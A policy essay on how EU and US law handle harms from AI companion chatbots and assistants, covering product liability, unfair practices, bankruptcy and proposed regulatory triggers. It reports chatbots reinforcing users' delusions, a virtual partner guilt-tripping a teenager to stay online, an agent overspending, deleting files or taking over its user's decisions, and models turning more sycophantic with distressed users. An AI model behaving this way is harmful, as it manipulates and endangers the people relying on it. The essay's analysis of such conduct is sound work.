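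The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) lists the types of damage covered: death or personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024) cites a chatbot inducing a user to self-harm as an example of psychological damage.

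A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after release, a factor that fits a chatbot with memory. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law says a manufacturer can also be liable for failing to update its software or monitor the risks. If the provider in Case A knew that its assistant reinforced delusions in long conversations and did not fix the problem, the user could argue that the assistant had become defective, even if it was safe enough at release.

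The user must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can make this easier in several ways:

- They can order the company to disclose evidence. For a chatbot, this could include conversation logs and internal tests.
- They presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
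- If proof is excessively difficult, they can accept that the defect, or its causing the damage, was likely.

The second rule again depends on the AI categories, because a company can break a safety rule only if the rule applies to its product. The EU's high-risk list omits companionship, so the user in Case A probably could not point to a breach of the high-risk rules. The user might instead claim a breach of Article 5's ban on manipulation, but that is difficult to prove. The user is also unlikely to show an "obvious malfunction" if every reply looks normal. The rule on excessive difficulty offers the best chance, but how much it helps will depend on how generously national courts apply it.

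Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but the limit is 25 years if medical evidence shows that the symptoms were slow to emerge.

### EU law on unfair practices

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission interprets such decisions to include continuing to use a service. A company whose virtual partner acts hurt each time a 15-year-old tries to log off might therefore be using an aggressive practice, even if she never spends any money. The directive gives extra protection to groups that are vulnerable because of age, mental infirmity or credulity, if the company could reasonably foresee the effect on them.

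Goutbeek thinks the principles are sound but the law is hard to enforce, because many of the harms happen in private conversations, outside the product's intended use, and affect some users much more than others. In a 2024 review, the Commission found that EU consumer law was not clear or effective enough against manipulative and addictive design. It estimated that illegal commercial practices online cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year.

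The Commission plans to address deceptive and addictive design, and personalised practices that exploit vulnerabilities, through the Digital Fairness Act. In April 2026 Goutbeek expected the proposal in the second half of the year. Even if it is prompt, there would be a long wait before the Act applies. The new product liability rules apply more than four years after the Commission proposed them in September 2022. The existing directive is therefore likely to be the main EU consumer law for companion apps for some time.

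### Harms that do not count, and harms nobody can prove

Both the FTC's unfairness test and the EU's liability rules require a certain kind of injury, and they do not require the same kind.

| Harm | FTC's unfairness test | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosed mental illness | Counts | Counts |
| Loneliness or a lost friendship | Ordinarily does not count on its own | Does not count on its own |
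| €400 that an agent wastes on unwanted subscriptions | Can count, especially if many users lose money | Does not count, because it is a purely financial loss |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Uncertain | Counts |

The second row describes much of what happens to people who rely too much on a chatbot. Requiring a medically recognised condition prevents lawsuits over ordinary disappointment, and the European Parliament wanted to go further by having a court-ordered expert confirm psychological harm. But because the condition must be medically recognised, a user can lose most of her friends over six months without suffering damage in the legal sense. The gradual loss of control over one's affairs in Case C is not a recognised injury either, although some of its consequences might be.

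Causation is a further obstacle, even for serious illness. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 in every 1,000 people develop a certain delusional disorder without using a chatbot, and 15 in every 1,000 similar people develop it with heavy use. Among a million heavy users, 15,000 would develop the disorder, 5,000 of them because of the chatbot. The chance that the chatbot caused any particular case would therefore be one in three. A US civil court normally requires more than one in two, so all 15,000 people would lose on these statistics alone.

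A person's conversation logs could improve those odds, for example by showing that the assistant introduced part of the delusion. Consumer protection is still better suited to this kind of harm than private lawsuits, as long as the regulator has the statistics. The FTC has to show only that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers in general, and 5,000 extra illnesses would count as substantial injury.

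In Europe, such statistics may be hard to obtain. Goutbeek points out that researchers who study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to register it and get it approved as a medical device. The same patients can use the chatbot at home without registration or approval.

### When the company cannot pay

A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them. That reason is weaker if the company may run out of money before it has to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (The Character.AI Team, 2026).

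Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without them. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, although investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

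On 2 December the company announced two winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (The Character.AI Team, 2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs would take over the platform for more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and certain legal claims. The News International reports that the cash part of the first bid is $24.7 million (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026). If Disney pays entirely in cash, the total cash would be $44.7 million, less than the company's debts. State regulators object to the sale, and a court hearing is due in December.

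It is unclear how much of this will go to people with injury claims. In US bankruptcies, lenders with security over a company's assets generally collect first, and people with unsettled injury claims usually share what is left with other creditors. Insurers or other defendants may still pay, as Google could in the Garcia settlement. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the assets free of old claims, so the platform and its 21 million user accounts could continue under a new owner that owes nothing to people the old company injured.

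During the negotiations on the EU directive, the European Parliament proposed letting member states compensate victims through national schemes if the liable company was insolvent. Requiring insurance would also help, and insurers would want to know about a chatbot's long-term users before setting a price. Such arrangements matter most for small companion apps, because the start-up in Case B, unlike a company such as Google, may have too few assets apart from its app to pay compensation.

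### The case for flexible standards

Despite these gaps, broad standards have an advantage over lists of AI categories because they can cover products that lawmakers did not predict. Congress wrote the ban on deceptive practices in 1938, and it applies to a chatbot that falsely claims to be a therapist. Applying it does not require deciding whether the chatbot's memory amounts to "sustaining a relationship". A provider also cannot avoid these standards by calling its virtual partner a wellness app, because the label is only one piece of evidence about what it sold.

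Flexible standards can also improve with experience. The first claims against social media companies for addictive design were controversial, but in August 2026 state attorneys general reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a "landmark" settlement with Meta. The states now use many of the same arguments against OpenAI. Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents and conversation logs that legislators rarely see when they write definitions.

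Companies object that they cannot tell in advance what the law requires. An industry representative told Bloomberg Law that the effect of the EU directive is unclear, particularly how courts will interpret "defectiveness" and the easier rules on proof. The complaint is fair because a start-up can check whether its product is on a list but cannot look up what a judge will consider safe enough. Large companies can manage this uncertainty more easily because they can afford lawyers and settlements.

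Uncertainty is less of a problem if companies can show that they took care. A provider that followed its users for six months, found that some were becoming deluded and changed its assistant would have a good defense against a claim of negligence or unfairness. But neither section 5 nor the EU directive generally requires such a study. A provider that expects few lawsuits, or expects to be bankrupt before they succeed, may decide not to pay for one.

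## Proposals to define by use or effect instead of by product type

Providers have little legal reason to study their long-term users, so several groups of researchers want legal duties to depend on how people use a chatbot or how it affects them, regardless of what its provider sells it as. Critics reply that such duties would be vague and intrusive, and that lawmakers should adopt narrow safeguards against documented harms.

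### Three triggers and 10,000 dependent users

In a hypothetical country, 20 million people use general assistants and 500,000 use companion apps. Of these users, 8,000 have become dependent on general assistants and 2,000 on companion apps. A law to protect these 10,000 people could define the products it covers by what the provider advertises, what the product can do, or how people use it.

| Trigger | Dependent users reached | Other users covered | What someone has to examine |
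|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing: the provider sells companionship | At most 2,000 | Up to 498,000 | Advertisements and app descriptions |
| Capability: the product can sustain a relationship | 10,000 | About 20.5 million | The product's behaviour in tests |
| Measured use: a user shows signs of dependence | 8,000, if monitoring detects 80% | About 205,000, if monitoring wrongly flags 1% | Conversations or time spent |

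Bills in several states, including Oklahoma, Missouri and Florida, use a version of the marketing trigger, which Gluck and Fryc call "intent-based". The trigger might reach fewer than 2,000 dependent users, because companies could market some companion apps as games or wellness tools. It also misses products with several uses. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* points out that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI all offer companion features.

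The capability trigger covers every dependent person in this example, but only about one in 2,050 of the people it covers is dependent. That is acceptable if the duty is light, but wasteful if every provider must treat every user as a patient.

If providers monitored use, fewer than four in 100 of the people they flagged would be dependent, although this approach looks more precise. A provider could reasonably ask everyone it flags how they are doing, but it should not lock them out. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses of this kind, starting when several signs recur together. They found that a sign's meaning depended on what accompanied it, such as distress or a lack of other support. They also had to remove 41 of their 155 transcripts by hand because these contained only role-play. A company's software would have to make the same distinction across millions of conversations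 to avoid mistaking a character's lovesickness for the user's.

Counting minutes is less intrusive than reading messages, but it could miss the user in Case A, as the timed reminders in US and Chinese rules can.

### Adding relationship-forming services to Annex III

Rauh and colleagues recommend that the EU classify AI services with "significant relationship-forming potential" as high-risk under the AI Act. Providers would have to assess safety before release, arrange human oversight and report incidents afterwards. The researchers studied companion apps, but their wording describes a capability, so it could also cover a general assistant. Listing such services explicitly would also settle where companions belong in the Act, which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes as uncertain.

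The proposal has the advantage of using existing duties. Rauh and colleagues suggest updating the list under the Act's own criteria, but the Commission cannot add a new area under those criteria, so legislators would probably have to amend the Act.

Legislators would also have to specify what providers should measure. Eom and colleagues object that the EU's risk framework was designed mainly for task-based systems. Unless the new entry required tests on accounts with long histories and follow-up of real users, a provider could comply by testing a new account for a few hours.

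### Emotional influence as a safety property of every model

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a system "affectively unsafe" if it infers, optimises for or influences people's emotional states and this causes harm even in normal use. Harm includes a reduced ability to manage one's own emotions, whether or not the person recognises it. The definition covers general assistants and recommendation algorithms as well as companions such as virtual partners. It would not cover Case C if the agent took over its user's decisions without affecting her emotions.

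The paper also compares existing rules on emotional harm, and finds them either detailed but narrow or broad but shallow:

- China's measures are the only framework it finds that explicitly prohibits several emotionally harmful practices, but they apply only to services with continuous emotional interaction.
- California and New York address companion chatbots.
- The EU AI Act covers far more systems, but mentions emotion explicitly only in connection with recognising it from biometric data.

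The comparison leaves out the Commission's guidelines on manipulation, which count dependence as a possible harm, and the newer duties towards minors in Washington and Colorado. The gap is therefore smaller for children than the paper suggests, but the paper's criticism holds for most adults.

Developers cannot yet measure much of what this definition requires. Ifländer and colleagues say the field lacks tests for cumulative effects, metrics for dependency and loss of autonomy, and reliable ways to label emotions across cultures. They cite a review of 144 public safety datasets, few of which dealt with emotional harm. Asking users is not enough either, because they may not notice gradual changes in their feelings. The proposal is a good research programme, but for now it would work poorly as a legal trigger because a company could not tell whether its own model was unsafe.

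Some emotional influence is already measurable. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In three scenarios, a user was considering a premature decision to change career, expand a business or emigrate. Each model went through each scenario six times in each of three emotional contexts (cold, neutral and distressed), which produced 324 conversations. Another model scored how strongly each reply endorsed the decision, from 0 to 100.

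Emotional context made the models more sycophantic, including the companies' top models. A second automated judge ranked the replies very similarly (a correlation of 0.89), and two human coders agreed with the scores fairly well (0.70). A regulator could require a test like this before a model's release without anyone reading a real conversation. But the test only measures the advice a model gives, not how six months of such advice affects a person.

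### Duties that follow the chatbot's role

Agarwal and colleagues propose setting duties according to the role a chatbot plays, such as friend, coach or romantic partner. Designers would state the intended role and choose safeguards to match. Policymakers would rank systems by their potential to cause dependency and behavioural harm, and the riskiest would face independent audits. Rules could also require standard reports on usage and an easy way for users to delete their accounts or take their data elsewhere.

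The researchers give romantic companions as an example of a high-risk role, but their data make it difficult to rank roles by risk, because a regulator would have to decide which of two harms is worse. Companions most often dominated a user's thinking when they were soulmates (32%) or romantic partners (29%), but disruption of daily life was more common with coaches, guardians and even friends (17%).

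It is also unclear who should decide a chatbot's role. If the provider does, the rule depends on intended purpose again, and the provider can relabel a virtual girlfriend as a "confidence coach". If the role depends on the user's experience, the provider has to analyse conversations to identify it. In Case A, the assistant changes from a reference tool to a confidant without any announcement. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not follow such changes.

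### A duty of care

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, argue that any list of specific risks will be too narrow. They would keep age limits, content filters, measures against unhealthy relationships and reporting duties, but add a general duty of care requiring providers of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. They would include general assistants because many of the most serious reported cases involved them. They argue that a company that profits from people's reliance should owe those people more, a principle they find in several areas of existing law.

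The duty does not require any specific measurement, so a provider would have to work out what a careful company would check. In Case A, that would surely include whether the assistant keeps confirming false beliefs.

Australia already has part of the legal framework needed. Its online safety code covers services, including chatbots, that can generate harmful material, and requires qualified staff to write a risk assessment. Penalties reach A$49.9 million. The code concentrates on content such as pornography and self-harm material, but the regulator can issue guidance that adds relationship risks. Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's approach the most balanced of those they compare. They disclose that one of them has an honorary advisory role with the regulator.

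Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object to open-ended liability. In the UK, similar pressure turned a proposed duty of care for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules that protect companies that follow them. Fraser and colleagues would let industry and regulators write guidance together, but following it would not by itself prove that a provider had taken enough care. Courts would limit the duty through familiar ideas such as reasonableness. The duty would cover harms that nobody has listed yet, but a company could obey every published rule and still lose in court. The researchers leave the details of the duty to later work.

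### IEEE 7014.1-2026

A technical standard could make such a duty more predictable. In February 2026, the engineering association IEEE (2026) approved IEEE 7014.1, a "recommended practice" on "emulated empathy" that companies can adopt voluntarily. McStay, who chaired the working group, explains that a system emulates empathy when it has only weak empathy but appears to have strong empathy. Weak empathy means detecting a person's emotional state and responding to it, as current AI systems can. Strong empathy adds feeling and a sense of responsibility.

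McStay describes this as a design property of any assistant tuned to sound warm, and believes it can give meaning to the UK's undefined phrase "intimate functionality". The standard's official scope is slightly different, covering general-purpose products "marketed as" companions, personal AI, agents, assistants and similar partners. This is a marketing trigger, but because the list includes assistants, it could reach most of the 8,000 people whom a narrower marketing trigger would miss, and could also cover the agent in Case C.

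The standard makes 29 recommendations covering a product's life from first concept to retirement. They call for developers to explain weak empathy to new users, repeat the explanation in long sessions, look for early signs of dependency and direct distressed users to human help. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* presents the standard as a benchmark that courts and regulators can cite. The lab supported the standard's development, so its assessment is not independent.

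Explaining weak empathy would have a limited effect because most of the British teenagers in McStay's survey already knew that AI cannot feel. Looking for dependency is more promising, but companies are not required to do it. McStay accepts that "a standard counts for little until regulators give it teeth", for example by citing it in codes of practice or purchasing rules.

### Four tests

None of the five proposals does well on every practical test. The ratings below are judgements, since no government has tried any of the proposals in full.

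| Proposal | Evasion | Privacy cost | Legal certainty | Possible loss of beneficial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III entry | Providers could dispute what "significant" means | Moderate, from monitoring after release | Fair, if guidelines define the term | Small providers might leave the EU |
| Emotional influence as a safety property | Hard, because labels do not matter | Low for laboratory tests, high for tracking users | Poor until better metrics exist | Models might become colder towards everyone |
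| Role-based duties | Easy if the provider names the role | High if someone tracks the actual role | Fair for fixed roles, poor for changing ones | Adults might lose romantic characters |
| Duty of care | Hard, once the duty covers a provider | Depends on what courts expect | Poor at first | Providers might block sensitive topics |
| IEEE 7014.1 | Easy, because it is voluntary | Moderate, from looking for dependency | Fair, but without legal force | Small |

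The last column matters to people who use companions. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users, who rejected both a ban and a lack of regulation. Some felt stigmatised by safety features meant to protect them. The researchers recruited them from online communities devoted to AI companions, so people who had left unhappily may be missing from the sample. Their accounts are still a reason not to respond to every sign of attachment with a helpline number.

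Strict rules can also push users toward less regulated products. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, warns that teenagers could switch to such products if they find a restricted version for under-18s inferior. Adults could do the same if a rule covers general assistants but cannot be enforced against small foreign apps.

### The case for narrow safeguards

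The most detailed case against broad duties comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that children's suicides and other serious cases justify regulation. Ambrose supports crisis referrals, parental controls, disclosure of paid content and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. Ambrose also wants Congress to fund research on how AI companions affect different groups.

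Ambrose would separate companions from general chatbots, so that rules about attachment do not burden a shop's customer service bot. The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026), a bill introduced in July, takes this approach, and Ambrose praises its tiers. The bill defines a companion chatbot as one whose primary purpose is education or simulating interpersonal contact. The provider of a general assistant could argue that neither is its product's primary purpose.

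Ambrose argues that vague duties of care would lead to frivolous lawsuits and make companies block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Ambrose also thinks "sycophancy" is too loose a term to regulate, because users disagree about what is flattery and what is politeness, and rejects "addiction" as unsupported by current research. Collecting logs of children's chats could out a gay teenager to hostile parents. Restrictions could also remove round-the-clock support in a country where a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million people.

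The points about privacy and over-blocking are persuasive, and any usage trigger has to address them. Separating companions from assistants is harder to defend, because so many of the teenagers in McStay's survey used ChatGPT.

Ambrose also cites evidence that people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. This explains why companies may keep sycophancy, but doesn't make it safe. Legislators could avoid the vague term "sycophancy" by requiring a specific test, such as whether a model endorses a risky decision more strongly when the user is upset.

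The main disagreement is about evidence. ITIF wants safeguards for documented harms. This makes sense for a crisis that leaves a clear record, but gradual harm is rarely documented because providers do not have to look for it. Public research funding would help, but outside researchers would still need access to users or their data.

### A study before a stronger duty

The triggers could apply in sequence, with a light duty producing the evidence that decides whether a heavier one applies. A company whose product can sustain a relationship would have to study a sample of its long-term users, and only poor results would lead to audits or design changes. The company would not have to scan everyone's messages for signs of dependence.

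In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 assistant users would contain only about four dependent people, so the provider would need to design the sample carefully. If half of the 8,000 dependent people were among the heaviest 1% of users, a group of 200,000, then 2% of that group would be dependent. A sample of 5,000 from the group would contain about 100 dependent people. The provider could identify the group from time spent, then ask for consent before sending questionnaires or looking at any conversations.

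People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and someone with a delusion may not report it. The study would also miss dependent people who use the product less, so it should include a smaller sample of lighter users. An outside body would have to choose the questions, because a provider could ask about enjoyment and leave out whether users still see their friends.
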